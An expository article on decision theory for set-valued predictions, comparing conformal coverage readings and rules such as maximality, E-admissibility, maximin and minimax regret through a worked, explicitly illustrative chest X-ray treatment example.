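# Decision rules for acting on set-valued predictions

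## What does a prediction set tell someone who has to act?

A prediction set is the set of outcomes that a predictor gives as possible for a given case. A model that reads chest X-rays might return "pneumonia or COVID-19" instead of a single diagnosis, and a model that forecasts demand might return an interval instead of one number. Some methods come with a statistical guarantee that the true outcome falls inside the set at a rate the user picks in advance, often 90% or 95%. This rate is called coverage. The doctor still has to choose a treatment, and coverage "by itself does not specify how to act", as Wang and Dobriban (2026) write in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*. Choosing an action from a set requires a decision rule, and the available rules differ, largely because they make different assumptions about what information the set carries.

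Statisticians faced this problem long before machine learning researchers did. Abraham Wald began developing statistical decision theory in 1939 and 1945, as Manski (2019) recounts in *Econometrics for Decision Making*. Wald defined a decision function as any mapping from data to a decision, as *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) stresses. Computing an interval and then acting on it is just one such mapping. Jerzy Neyman, who devised confidence intervals, nonetheless has the user compute the interval and then "assert (or act on the assumption)" that the true value lies inside it, in a 1977 passage that Andrews and Chen (2025) quote in *Certified Decisions*.

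Researchers in imprecise probability instead derive set-valued predictions from a credal set, which Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, define as a set of probability distributions that are all candidates for an imprecisely known true one. A credal classifier compares classes in pairs, drops a class if one other class is more probable under every distribution in the credal set, and returns the rest (*Updating with incomplete observations*, 2014). In *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (2012), the classifier returns several classes when the most probable one changes with the prior, the distribution assumed before seeing any data.

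### The decision problem

An agent faces a case x whose outcome y is unknown. The agent has a list of actions, and a utility u(a, y) gives the value of taking action a when the outcome turns out to be y. Some authors work with losses, where lower is better; subtracting every utility from a fixed number turns one into the other. The agent receives the prediction set C(x), written S once the case is fixed, along with the miscoverage level α, which is the share of misses that the user tolerates. (A predictor could report a probability for every outcome instead, and for some agents that is the better input.)

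*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example small enough to work through by hand. A model sorts chest X-rays into four conditions, and the doctor has four actions. The utilities are as follows.

| Action | If Normal | If Pneumonia | If COVID-19 | If Lung Opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Antibiotics | 2 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
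| Quarantine | 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| Additional Testing | 4 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

Each condition has one action worth 10. No Action is right for a healthy patient and worth almost nothing for anyone else, while Additional Testing is worth at least 4 for every condition. Kiyani and colleagues drew up these numbers with AI assistance and say their method works with any other utilities, so the numbers are not clinical advice. The table treats Additional Testing as a final action with a fixed value, whereas a real hospital would use the test result to choose what to do next.

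### How split conformal prediction builds a set

Conformal prediction is a family of methods for building sets with guaranteed coverage. The most widely used is split conformal prediction, which *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes for a classifier in four steps.

1. Train a model, and keep back n labelled cases that it has not seen. These are the calibration data.
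2. Give each calibration case a score: one minus the probability that the model assigned to the true label. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new case, put into the set every label whose score would be at most q. These are the labels to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

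With α = 0.1 and 19 calibration patients, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q is the second-largest score. If the two largest scores are 0.72 and 0.88, then q = 0.72, and a label needs a probability of at least 0.28 to enter the set. For a new patient, the model gives Pneumonia 0.50, COVID-19 0.32, Lung Opacity 0.10 and Normal 0.08, so the prediction set is S = {Pneumonia, COVID-19}.

The argument for coverage assumes that the 19 calibration patients and the new patient are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order leaves the joint distribution of their data unchanged. Independent draws from one population meet this condition. Under exchangeability, the score of the new patient's true label is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking (ignoring ties). The set contains the true label whenever that score is among the lowest 18, which happens with probability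 18/20.

This argument holds even with a bad model, whose sets are still valid but useless. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are random noise, the sets contain a random selection of labels, just large enough to reach the target coverage. The argument does require the calibration data and new cases to be exchangeable, so a hospital that buys a new scanner after calibrating has no guarantee until it calibrates again.

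### What the guarantee covers

In symbols, the guarantee is P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α. Statisticians call this marginal coverage because the probability averages over which calibration cases the hospital collects and which patient arrives next. Coverage can therefore be lower than 1 − α for a particular set of calibration cases or for some kinds of patients.

The calibration sample is the easier one to deal with, because more data fixes the problem. A hospital calibrates once, and its actual coverage from then on may be above or below 90%. For independent draws and scores without ties, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the distribution of actual coverage as a Beta distribution with mean 1 − α and variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2). With 19 calibration patients, the standard deviation is about 6.5 percentage points, and roughly one hospital in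 twelve would have coverage under 80%. With 500 patients, it falls to about 1.3 points.

The guarantee is an average over patients, and more data does not change that. Suppose four patients in five have clear images, and the sets are right for 98% of them. The rest have unclear images, and the sets are right for 58% of them. The average is 90% and the guarantee holds, but a doctor treating the second group is relying on sets that are wrong about two times in five.

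Conditional coverage, P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every x, would rule this out. Where x takes only a few values, say "clear" and "unclear", the method can achieve it by computing a separate q for each value. But X-ray images hardly ever repeat, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when features vary continuously, any method that guarantees conditional coverage for every distribution must include each label, however absurd, with probability at least 1 − α in every case. This is because a finite sample can always miss a small group of cases in which outcomes behave differently, and a method that covers those cases too has to allow for any label. Such a method can do no better than a procedure that ignores the X-ray and returns all four labels with probability 0.9 and the empty set otherwise.

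Weaker versions are achievable. One is coverage within a few groups chosen beforehand. *Conformal Prediction* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines another, class-conditional coverage, which requires the rate to hold separately among the patients who truly have each condition. A doctor may well care more about this than about the overall rate, because if COVID-19 is rare in the data, the sets can miss most COVID-19 patients and still reach 90% overall.

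### What the set leaves out

The set S = {Pneumonia, COVID-19} does not show which condition is likelier. The patient above had 0.50 for Pneumonia and 0.32 for COVID-19, but a patient with those figures swapped would get the same set. The better treatment depends on which condition is likelier. If the patient has one of the two conditions and the chance of pneumonia is 90%, Antibiotics has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 3 = 9.3, and Quarantine has 3.7. If the chance of pneumonia is 10%, Antibiotics has 3.7 and Quarantine has 9.3.

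Prediction sets leave out probabilities partly on purpose. The model's own probabilities come with no guarantee and may be far off. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, add that a probability distribution is a poor way to express ignorance, because equal probabilities for heads and tails could come from someone who knows that the coin is fair or from someone who knows nothing about it. A set avoids this ambiguity, since a larger set is simply a weaker claim. But an agent who could have used good probabilities is still worse off without them.

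A prediction set also doesn't show how likely it is to be wrong. The 10% is the procedure's average error rate, and the chance of error for an individual set can be very different. With the threshold of 0.28, a patient for whom the model gives probabilities of 0.27, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.24 gets an empty set, which is certainly wrong. A set that contains all four labels is certainly right, and the same procedure with 90% coverage can produce both kinds of set. Size is some indication of the risk, because a sensible score produces larger sets for harder cases, but a model that gives a wrong label a high probability also produces a small set.

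Finally, the set gives no detail about the labels outside it. Suppose that S = {Normal} and the doctor takes No Action. If the set is wrong, the patient has pneumonia, COVID-19 or a lung opacity, and the doctor cannot tell from S which is most likely. Standard conformal prediction is also not designed to keep the most harmful outcomes in the set. As Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe, it involves no loss function, so leaving out COVID-19 counts exactly as much as leaving out Normal.

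### Two readings of the set

Decision rules for imprecise probability start from a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions. To apply these rules to a prediction set S, an agent must specify which distributions S does not rule out. Each action then has a range of expected utilities, from the lowest to the highest that the distributions in the credal set give. Credal sets go back to Isaac Levi and Peter Walley, both cited in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (Chau et al., 2026).

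On the strict reading, the outcome is certainly in S. The credal set then contains every distribution Q with Q(S) = 1, however Q divides the probability among the members of S. This follows Neyman's advice, applied here to predictions, to act on the assumption that the set is right.

Under the coverage reading, the outcome is in S with probability at least 1 − α, and the remaining probability may fall anywhere, so the credal set contains every distribution Q with Q(S) ≥ 1 − α. Wang and Dobriban build their method on this reading. They object to the strict reading because it ignores a probability of up to α, which may fall on the outcomes with the largest losses.

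For S = {Pneumonia, COVID-19} and α = 0.1, the two readings give these ranges of expected utility.

| Action | Strict reading | Coverage reading |
|---|---|---|
| No Action | 0 to 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Antibiotics | 3 to 10 | 2.9 to 10 |
| Quarantine | 3 to 10 | 2.9 to 10 |
| Additional Testing | 7 to 8 | 6.7 to 8.2 |

The low end for Additional Testing is 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 4 = 6.7, which puts probability 0.9 on Pneumonia, its worse outcome inside S, and 0.1 on Normal, its worst outcome outside S. The readings barely differ here because no outcome outside S is disastrous for any action. The gap grows with α and with how much damage an outcome outside S can do.

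Conformal prediction also induces its own credal set. *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2024) uses imprecise highest density sets, which are sets of outcomes whose probability reaches a fixed level under every distribution in a credal set. *Conformal Prediction Regions are Imprecise Highest Density Regions* (2025) proves that the conformal set is an imprecise highest density set for a credal set derived from the conformal p-values, where a label's p-value is the share of scores at least as high as the score that the label would get. But that credal set depends on the p-values of all the labels, and an agent who receives only S and α does not have them.

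The coverage reading takes the 90% at face value, which for a single patient assumes more than split conformal prediction guarantees. Requiring Q(S) ≥ 0.9 for this patient, given this X-ray, is requiring conditional coverage, and the impossibility result shows that this can't be guaranteed. If the patient belongs to the group with unclear images, the right condition might be Q(S) ≥ 0.58. The lowest expected utility of Additional Testing is then 0.58 × 7 + 0.42 × 4 = 5.74, compared with 6.7 in the table.

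Wang and Dobriban derive their rule for an idealised set with conditional coverage, but openly apply it to ordinary conformal sets and justify this with experiments. In *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, Simeone (2026) likewise proves his results for a set that is valid given the observation, and notes that conformal prediction provides only the weaker, marginal validity. Kiyani and colleagues evaluate a whole policy rather than individual cases, over all joint distributions of cases and outcomes that satisfy the marginal guarantee.

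The strict reading needs a weaker guarantee, even though it is literally false for up to one patient in ten. Whenever S contains the true condition, Additional Testing yields at least 7. The same reasoning applies to any set and any action, because an action's utility can fall below its worst value over the conditions in the set only if the set omits the true condition. Marginal coverage therefore ensures that such a bound holds at least 90% of the time across all patients, but it doesn't limit how bad the remaining cases can be.

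## Which actions can be ruled out?

With a credal set, each action has a range of expected utilities, and the ranges of different actions usually overlap. The agent can still discard an action if another action is better under every distribution in the set. Interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility are three rules for discarding actions. Each returns the remaining actions, which may be a single action or the whole original list.

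### Definitions

Let M be the credal set. The expected utility of action a under a distribution Q is E_Q[u(a)] = Σ_y Q(y) × u(a, y), summed over all outcomes y. The definitions below follow *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007).

- Interval dominance discards a if some action b has a lowest expected utility over M that is higher than the highest expected utility of a.
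- Maximality discards a if some action b has E_Q[u(b)] > E_Q[u(a)] for every Q in M. In other words, the lowest expected value of the difference u(b, y) − u(a, y) is above zero.
- E-admissibility keeps a only if there is at least one Q in M under which no other action has a higher expected utility.

Interval dominance compares b under the distribution that is worst for b with a under the distribution that is best for a. These distributions usually differ, and at most one of them can be right. For this reason, Denœux (2019) says in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* that interval dominance arguably keeps too many actions. Maximality instead compares the two actions under the same distribution each time.

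Maximality and E-admissibility are similar, but E-admissibility is stricter. Maximality keeps an action if, for each alternative, there is some distribution under which the action does at least as well. That distribution can differ from one alternative to the next. E-admissibility keeps an action only if it does at least as well as every alternative under the same distribution.

Every E-admissible action is maximal, and every maximal action survives interval dominance, so the three lists are nested. If a is E-admissible, it has the highest expected utility under some Q in M. No b beats a under that Q, so no b beats a under every distribution in M, and a is maximal. If interval dominance discards a because of b, then b's lowest expected utility over M is above a's highest. So b is better than a under every Q in M, and maximality discards a too.

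Maximality and E-admissibility coincide when there are only two actions, because each action then needs a distribution under which it does at least as well as just one alternative. Troffaes notes that they also coincide if the agent can randomise between actions and counts every random mixture as an action.

### What the rules become for a prediction set

On the strict reading, M contains every distribution on S, including those that put all the probability on one outcome. An average can't fall outside the range of the values that go into it, so an action's lowest expected utility is its worst utility over S, and its highest is its best. Interval dominance rules out an action a if a's best utility over S is below the worst utility over S of some other action b.

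By the same argument, the lowest expected value of u(b, y) − u(a, y) is its smallest value over S. Maximality therefore discards a if some b is strictly better than a for every outcome in S. Neither test involves probabilities any more, and a doctor could do both by hand.

E-admissibility is stricter. When there are finitely many outcomes and actions, it discards an action a exactly when some random mixture of the other actions has strictly higher utility than a for every outcome in S. A random mixture is a plan such as "No Action with probability 0.28, otherwise Antibiotics", and its utility for each outcome is the weighted average of its actions' utilities. Such a mixture is enough to rule out a because it has higher expected utility than a under every Q. The mixture's expected utility is an average over its actions, so under each Q at least one of them must also have higher expected utility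 than a, and a is never best.

The other direction follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem, applied to a game in which one player picks an action, the other picks an outcome in S, and the first player receives the utility of the chosen action minus the utility of a. If a is best under no distribution, then for any distribution the second player might use, the first player has an action with higher expected utility than a. By the theorem, the first player also has a single mixture of actions with higher expected utility than a on every outcome in S. Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*, prove a more general duality result that yields the same test.

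### Two sets worked through

Here are the ranges of utility for two prediction sets in the X-ray example.

| Action | S = {Normal, Pneumonia} | S = {Normal, Lung Opacity} |
|---|---|---|
| No Action | 0 to 10 | 1 to 10 |
| Antibiotics | 2 to 10 | 2 to 4 |
| Quarantine | 2 to 3 | 2 to 4 |
| Additional Testing | 4 to 7 | 4 to 10 |

When S = {Normal, Pneumonia}, Additional Testing is worth at least 4 and Quarantine is worth at most 3, so interval dominance rules out Quarantine. The other three actions stay because each has a best value of 7 or more. Maximality gives the same result. Additional Testing beats Quarantine by 2 for a healthy patient and by 4 for one with pneumonia, but none of the three remaining actions beats another on both conditions.

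For E-admissibility, let p be the probability of Normal. The expected utilities of the three remaining actions are:

- No Action: 10p
- Antibiotics: 2p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 8p
- Additional Testing: 4p + 7(1 − p) = 7 − 3p

Additional Testing is at least as good as No Action if 7 − 3p ≥ 10p, which means p ≤ 7/13, or about 0.54. It is at least as good as Antibiotics if 7 − 3p ≥ 10 − 8p, which means p ≥ 0.6. No value of p meets both conditions, so E-admissibility rules out Additional Testing as well as Quarantine. Choosing No Action with probability 0.28 and Antibiotics with probability 0.72 is better than Additional Testing whether or not the patient has pneumonia. This mixture is worth 4.24 for a healthy patient and 7.2 for a patient with pneumonia, compared with 4 and 7 for Additional Testing. Any probability of No Action between 0.25 and 0.3 would also work. Maximin, unlike E-admissibility,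 would pick Additional Testing here.

With S = {Normal, Lung Opacity}, Additional Testing beats both Antibiotics and Quarantine by 2 for a healthy patient and by 6 for a patient with a lung opacity. Maximality therefore rules out Antibiotics and Quarantine and keeps No Action and Additional Testing. Both remaining actions are also E-admissible, because No Action is best when the probability p of Normal is above 0.6 and Additional Testing is best when p is below 0.6.

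Interval dominance keeps all four actions if it requires the worst value of one action to be higher than the best value of another, because the worst value of Additional Testing is 4 and the best value of both Antibiotics and Quarantine is also 4. Denœux requires it only to be "at least as high", so under that definition the tie rules out both. Under either definition, there is little reason to keep Antibiotics, because the two tied values are for different patients. Additional Testing is worth 10 and Antibiotics 4 for a patient with a lung opacity, while for a healthy patient they are worth 4 and 2.

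Ties can cause problems for maximality too. Suppose the hospital had no further tests to offer and S = {Normal, Pneumonia}. Quarantine would be worth 2 for a healthy patient and 3 for one with pneumonia, while Antibiotics would be worth 2 and 10. Antibiotics is much better if the patient has pneumonia, but the two actions tie if the patient is healthy, so maximality as defined above keeps Quarantine. Troffaes avoids this by first removing any action if another is at least as good for every outcome and better for at least one.

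None of these rules can discard an action that is uniquely best for some outcome in S. Such an action is E-admissible, because the agent cannot exclude the distribution that puts all the probability on that outcome. In this example each condition has its own ideal action, so at least as many actions remain as there are labels in S. With S = {Pneumonia, COVID-19}, the set from the earlier example, all three rules discard only No Action, and with all four labels in S they discard nothing.

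### Allowing for a miss

The strict reading, which gives no weight to outcomes outside S, ruled out Additional Testing. On the coverage reading, outcomes outside S may have a total probability of up to α. Additional Testing is worth 8 for COVID-19 and 10 for Lung Opacity, while No Action and Antibiotics are of little use for either, so even a small probability outside S might be enough to keep Additional Testing from being ruled out.

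Let n, m, c and l be the probabilities of Normal, Pneumonia, COVID-19 and Lung Opacity. Subtracting the expected utilities gives two conditions for Additional Testing to be best:

- against No Action: 7m + 8c + 9l ≥ 6n
- against Antibiotics: 2n + 5c + 6l ≥ 3m

(Quarantine is not a threat while c is small.) Multiply the condition against No Action by 5 and the condition against Antibiotics by 13, then add them. After collecting terms, this gives

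105c + 123l ≥ 4(n + m).

The four probabilities add up to 1, so n + m = 1 − c − l, and the inequality becomes

109c + 127l ≥ 4.

Probability on Lung Opacity does more to satisfy this condition than the same probability on COVID-19, so the smallest total outside S that satisfies it has c = 0 and l = 4/127, or about 3.1%. Additional Testing can't be best with less than that outside S, but at exactly 4/127 it can tie for best. If Normal has probability 69/127, Pneumonia 54/127 and Lung Opacity 4/127, then No Action, Antibiotics and Additional Testing all have an expected utility of 694/127, or about 5.46. Additional Testing is therefore E-admissible whenever α is at least 4/127. If the probability outside S could only go to COVID-19, the threshold would be 4/109, or about 3.7%.

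The multipliers 5 and 13 correspond to a mixture of No Action and Antibiotics in the ratio 5 to 13. This mixture beats Additional Testing by 0.22 for every condition in S, but loses to it by 6.83 if the patient has a lung opacity, which is outside S. Even a small chance that the patient's condition is outside S can therefore outweigh the mixture's advantage.

At the usual α levels of 5% or 10%, all three rules keep Additional Testing and discard only Quarantine. A hospital could set α to 3% to exclude Additional Testing, but conformal sets grow as α falls, so this patient's set might then include Lung Opacity.

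The case against Quarantine holds for larger values of α, but how large depends on the rule. On the coverage reading, Quarantine's highest expected utility is 3(1 − α) + 10α, with the remaining probability α placed on COVID-19. This reaches 4, the lowest value for Additional Testing, at α = 1/7, or about 14%, and from there on interval dominance keeps Quarantine. Maximality uses the lowest expected value of Additional Testing minus Quarantine, which is 2(1 − α) − 2α and stays above zero until α reaches one half. For patients with unclear images, whose sets may be right only 58% of the time, interval dominance would therefore keep Quarantine, while maximality would still discard it.

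### The cost of computing each rule

To test whether a is E-admissible, a program searches for a distribution Q that satisfies a list of linear conditions:

- Q(y) ≥ 0 for every outcome y, and the Q(y) add up to 1;
- the Q(y) for the outcomes in S add up to at least 1 − α;
- for every other action b, the sum of Q(y) × [u(a, y) − u(b, y)] over all outcomes is at least 0.

If such a Q exists, a is E-admissible. Setting α = 0 gives the strict reading. Checking whether Q exists is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that ordinary software solves quickly. Denœux's version lets a fall short of each rival by some allowance and minimises the total allowance. The action is E-admissible if the minimum is zero. The 3.1% threshold comes from using the same program to minimise the probability outside S.

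For a general credal set, interval dominance and maximality also need linear programs, because finding a lowest expected utility is an optimisation problem. With k actions, Troffaes counts 2k programs for interval dominance, k² − k for maximality and k for E-admissibility. For 100 actions, that is 200, 9,900 and 100 programs respectively. The programs for E-admissibility are larger, because each contains a condition for every other action.

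Denœux, by contrast, says E-admissibility takes much more computation than maximality. The two accounts are compatible, because Denœux works with belief functions, which assign weights to sets of outcomes and have a simple formula for the lowest expected utility. A prediction set on the coverage reading is a belief function with weight 1 − α on S and weight α on the set of all outcomes. The lowest expected value of any quantity is then (1 − α) times its minimum over S plus α times its minimum over all outcomes. So for prediction sets, only E-admissibility needs a linear program.

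*Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions* (Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, 2019) gives a faster way to find the maximal actions when the credal set is more complicated. Its algorithm picks any one distribution in the credal set and sorts the actions by expected utility under it. The top action is E-admissible and therefore maximal. The algorithm compares each other action only with those ranked above it, because an action ranked below it can't beat it under every distribution. This cuts the worst-case number of comparisons to half of k² − k. In benchmarks on randomly generated problems, the algorithm was the fastest in every scenario.

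Troffaes had suggested running interval dominance first, as a quick filter. Nakharutai and colleagues found that this helped one earlier algorithm, which solves a single large program per action, but not the other earlier algorithm or their own. The amount of computation doesn't matter with four treatments and a prediction set, but it starts to matter when each action combines many smaller choices and the list of actions runs into the thousands.

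### Arguments for each rule

Isaac Levi argues for E-admissibility on the grounds that the agent may permissibly use any distribution in the credal set, and that there is no reason to choose an action that none of them recommends. When the doctor has S = {Normal, Pneumonia}, No Action is better than Additional Testing if the chance that the patient is healthy is above 5/9, and Antibiotics is better if the chance is below 5/9. At exactly 5/9, both are better. So on the strict reading, a doctor who orders Additional Testing can be sure, without learning more about the patient, that some other action has a higher expected utility.

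But the doctor doesn't know which one, and Peter Walley's approach takes this into account. Walley starts from the prices that an agent would pay for uncertain rewards. The agent prefers b to a if they would pay something to have b instead of a, whichever distribution in the credal set is right. Swapping Additional Testing for No Action gains 6 if the patient is healthy and loses 7 if the patient has pneumonia. Swapping it for Antibiotics loses 2 if the patient is healthy and gains 3 if the patient has pneumonia. The doctor has no reason to pay for either swap, so Additional Testing is maximal. Denœux adds that maximality makes sense even to someone with no interest in imprecise probability, because if it rules out a in favour of b, a person who chooses b expects to do better than one who chooses a, even under the distribution most favourable to a.

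Troffaes leans towards E-admissibility because a random mixture of other options can beat a maximal option but not an E-admissible one. In one example, a coin's chance of heads lies between 28% and 70%, and a maximal option pays 2.35 whatever happens. A second option pays 0 on heads and 4 on tails, and a third pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. An agent who takes the second with probability 20% and the third with probability 80% has an expected payment of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

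The strength of Troffaes's argument depends on whether the agent can and would randomise. The mixture that beats Additional Testing leaves a patient with pneumonia untreated 28% of the time, and few hospitals would choose treatments by lottery. A defender of the mixture can answer that the utilities already account for that harm, and the mixture still scores 7.2 against 7. If randomising is allowed, the mixtures count as actions, and maximality rules out Additional Testing too. If it isn't, Troffaes's argument is much weaker, but Levi's still stands because it doesn't depend on randomising.

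Interval dominance has fewer defenders. Its main attraction is speed. It also needs only a best and a worst case for each action, which helps if different people assess the actions. A further drawback, which Troffaes points out, is that it can't be used with dynamic programming. That method solves a series of decisions, such as when a hospital tests first and treats afterwards, by working backwards from the last decision and dropping bad options along the way.

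For a prediction set, maximality takes almost no computation and rules out at least as many actions as interval dominance, so there is little reason to use interval dominance alone. Choosing between maximality and E-admissibility is harder in principle, but in this example both give the same result once the agent allows for a 5% or 10% chance that the true outcome is outside the set.

### When the actions are labels

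In credal classification, the agent names the condition rather than treating it. The actions are the labels, with utility 1 for the right label and 0 for a wrong one, so the expected utility of naming a label is its probability. Both rules again return a set of labels. Maximality keeps those that remain after the pairwise comparison of classes described earlier, and E-admissibility keeps those that are most probable under at least one distribution in the credal set.

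The classifier in *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* uses maximality. It averages many models and forms its credal set by letting each model's prior weight vary, with a floor of 1%. For every pair of labels, it finds the weights that minimize the ratio of the first label's probability to the second's, and drops the second label if that minimum is above one.

With two classes, interval dominance and maximality agree, because both drop a class when the other has a probability above one half under every distribution. Corani and Mignatti (2014), in *Credal Model Averaging for classification*, used a classifier that follows this rule to predict where Alpine marmots have burrows. When it returned both classes, a classifier with a single prior was almost guessing at random. A single label would have been unreliable in these cases, which in some settings is a reason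 to pass them to a human.

*Skeptical binary inferences in multi-label problems with sets of probabilities* (Carranza Alarcón and Destercke, 2022) illustrates a peculiarity of E-admissibility using an example with four possible predictions and four distributions.

| Prediction | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Distribution 3 | Distribution 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
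| 01 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 11 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Maximality keeps all four predictions. E-admissibility drops 01 because it is never the most probable. This holds only if the credal set contains just these four distributions and not their averages. The average of distributions 1 and 4 gives every prediction a probability of 0.25, so if the set includes it, 01 ties for most probable and E-admissibility keeps it. Adding averages never changes which actions maximality keeps, because an action that is better than another under two distributions is also better under any average of them.

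Recent credal classifiers tend to use neural networks. In *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025) train several networks from different random seeds and take all weighted averages of their predictions as the credal set. If the total uncertainty is too high, the system abstains and reports whether the cause is noisy data or a lack of knowledge. Otherwise it returns a set of labels that should contain the right one with high probability. This output is a prediction set, so a user who has to choose a treatment still needs a decision rule.

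*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) instead turns the predictions of several networks into a probability interval for each class, which interval dominance needs. But intervals lose some information. Suppose one network gives three classes the probabilities 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and another gives them 0.38, 0.30 and 0.32. Both networks rank the first class above the second, but interval dominance keeps both classes because their intervals, 0.38 to 0.50 and 0.30 to 0.40, overlap.

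A classifier can also return several labels without a credal set. *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) merges an ensemble's predictions into one distribution and chooses the set of labels with the highest expected utility, where a correct set has less utility the more labels it contains. For the patient with probabilities of 0.50 for Pneumonia and 0.32 for COVID-19, if a correct pair has 0.65 of the utility of a correct single label, naming both gives an expected utility of 0.65 × 0.82 = 0.53, which is better than 0.50 for Pneumonia alone. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) uses a credal set, but its worst-case rule returns a single distribution rather than a set of labels.

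The set that a dominance rule returns is easy to mistake for a prediction set, which can lead to a worse decision. Suppose the credal set contains only distributions very close to the model's probabilities for that patient: 0.50 for Pneumonia, 0.32 for COVID-19, 0.10 for Lung Opacity and 0.08 for Normal. Pneumonia is the most probable label under all of them, so the credal classifier returns {Pneumonia}. A doctor who reads this as "the patient has pneumonia" will give Antibiotics, which has an expected utility of about 6.5, compared with about 7.4 for Additional Testing. The classifier dropped COVID-19 because it was less probable than pneumonia, although its probability was still nearly one in three. An agent with access to the credal set should therefore apply the rules directly to the treatments, without first reducing the credal set to a set of labels.

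## How should one action be picked from those that remain?

When the prediction set is S = {Normal, Pneumonia}, E-admissibility leaves the doctor with No Action and Antibiotics, and maximality also leaves Additional Testing. To choose one, the doctor needs something that the credal set does not contain, such as an attitude to bad outcomes or to missed opportunities. The best-known rules for making this choice select different actions for this patient.

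### Five rules

- Maximin, which goes back to Wald, picks the action whose worst utility over S is highest.
- Γ-maximin picks the action whose lowest expected utility over the credal set is highest.
- Hurwicz's rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, gives each action a score of w times its best utility over S plus (1 − w) times its worst, and picks the highest score. The agent chooses the optimism weight w, a number between 0 and 1.
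- Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed, picks the action whose largest regret over S is smallest. The regret of an action for a given outcome is the utility of the best available action for that outcome minus the utility of the action itself.
- Levi's two-step rule discards every action that is not E-admissible and then applies Γ-maximin to the rest.

On the strict reading, an action's lowest expected utility is its worst utility over S, so Γ-maximin and maximin are the same rule. The doctor can apply all five rules using the table.

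| Action | Normal | Pneumonia | Worst | Best | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Antibiotics | 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Quarantine | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Additional Testing | 4 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 6 |

Maximin picks Additional Testing, with a worst case of 4. Minimax regret also picks it, with a largest regret of 6. Levi's rule has already discarded Additional Testing, so it picks Antibiotics, whose worst case (2) is better than that of No Action (0).

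Under Hurwicz's rule, Additional Testing scores 4 + 3w, Antibiotics 2 + 8w and No Action 10w. The choice switches from Additional Testing to Antibiotics at w = 0.4, and No Action ties with Antibiotics only at w = 1. The prediction set gives the doctor no basis for choosing w.

Maximin and minimax regret agree only in certain special cases, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026). The X-ray example is one of them. The best action for each condition has a utility of 10, so regret is always 10 minus utility, and the action with the highest worst-case utility also has the lowest worst-case regret.

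Γ-maximin differs from maximin once the agent knows more than S. Suppose other evidence puts the chance that the patient is healthy between 30% and 50%. The lowest expected utility is 6 for Antibiotics and 5.5 for Additional Testing, so Γ-maximin picks Antibiotics, while maximin still picks Additional Testing. But Γ-maximin only protects against not knowing the probabilities. As Löhr and colleagues point out, it can allow a severe risk if the risk is known. If a treatment has utility 10 for 99% of patients and −50 for the other 1%, its expected utility is 9.4, so Γ-maximin ranks it above a treatment with utility 9 for everyone.

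### An action that no probability recommends

Maximin picks Additional Testing even though, at every probability of Normal, either No Action or Antibiotics has an expected utility at least 0.22 higher. Troffaes finds the same conflict in the coin example, where Γ-maximin picks the option that always gives 2.35. However, Γ-maximin never picks an action that maximality discards.

Hurwicz's rule can also pick Additional Testing. No Action has its best case when the patient is healthy, so its score is its expected value if the patient is healthy with probability w. Antibiotics and Additional Testing have their best case when the patient has pneumonia, so their scores are their expected values if the patient is healthy with probability 1 − w. Because the rule compares actions under different probabilities, it can choose an action that isn't best under any one of them. Maximin is the most extreme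 case, with w = 0.

One defence of maximin is that it guarantees a minimum for the patient's actual utility, not just for the expected utility. If S contains the true condition, Additional Testing yields at least 4, while Levi's choice, Antibiotics, yields only 2 if the patient is healthy. A doctor who must answer for each case may care more about this minimum than about an expected utility that depends on an unknown probability. Kiyani and colleagues prove that maximin is optimal for one objective of this kind. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, makes a similar case for Γ-maximin, which guarantees a minimum expected utility. Γ-maximin suits a payer or regulator who needs a conclusion that holds under every distribution compatible with the evidence. But Iskandar says to read it as an analysis of guaranteed value, not as the one correct way to decide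 with imprecise probabilities.

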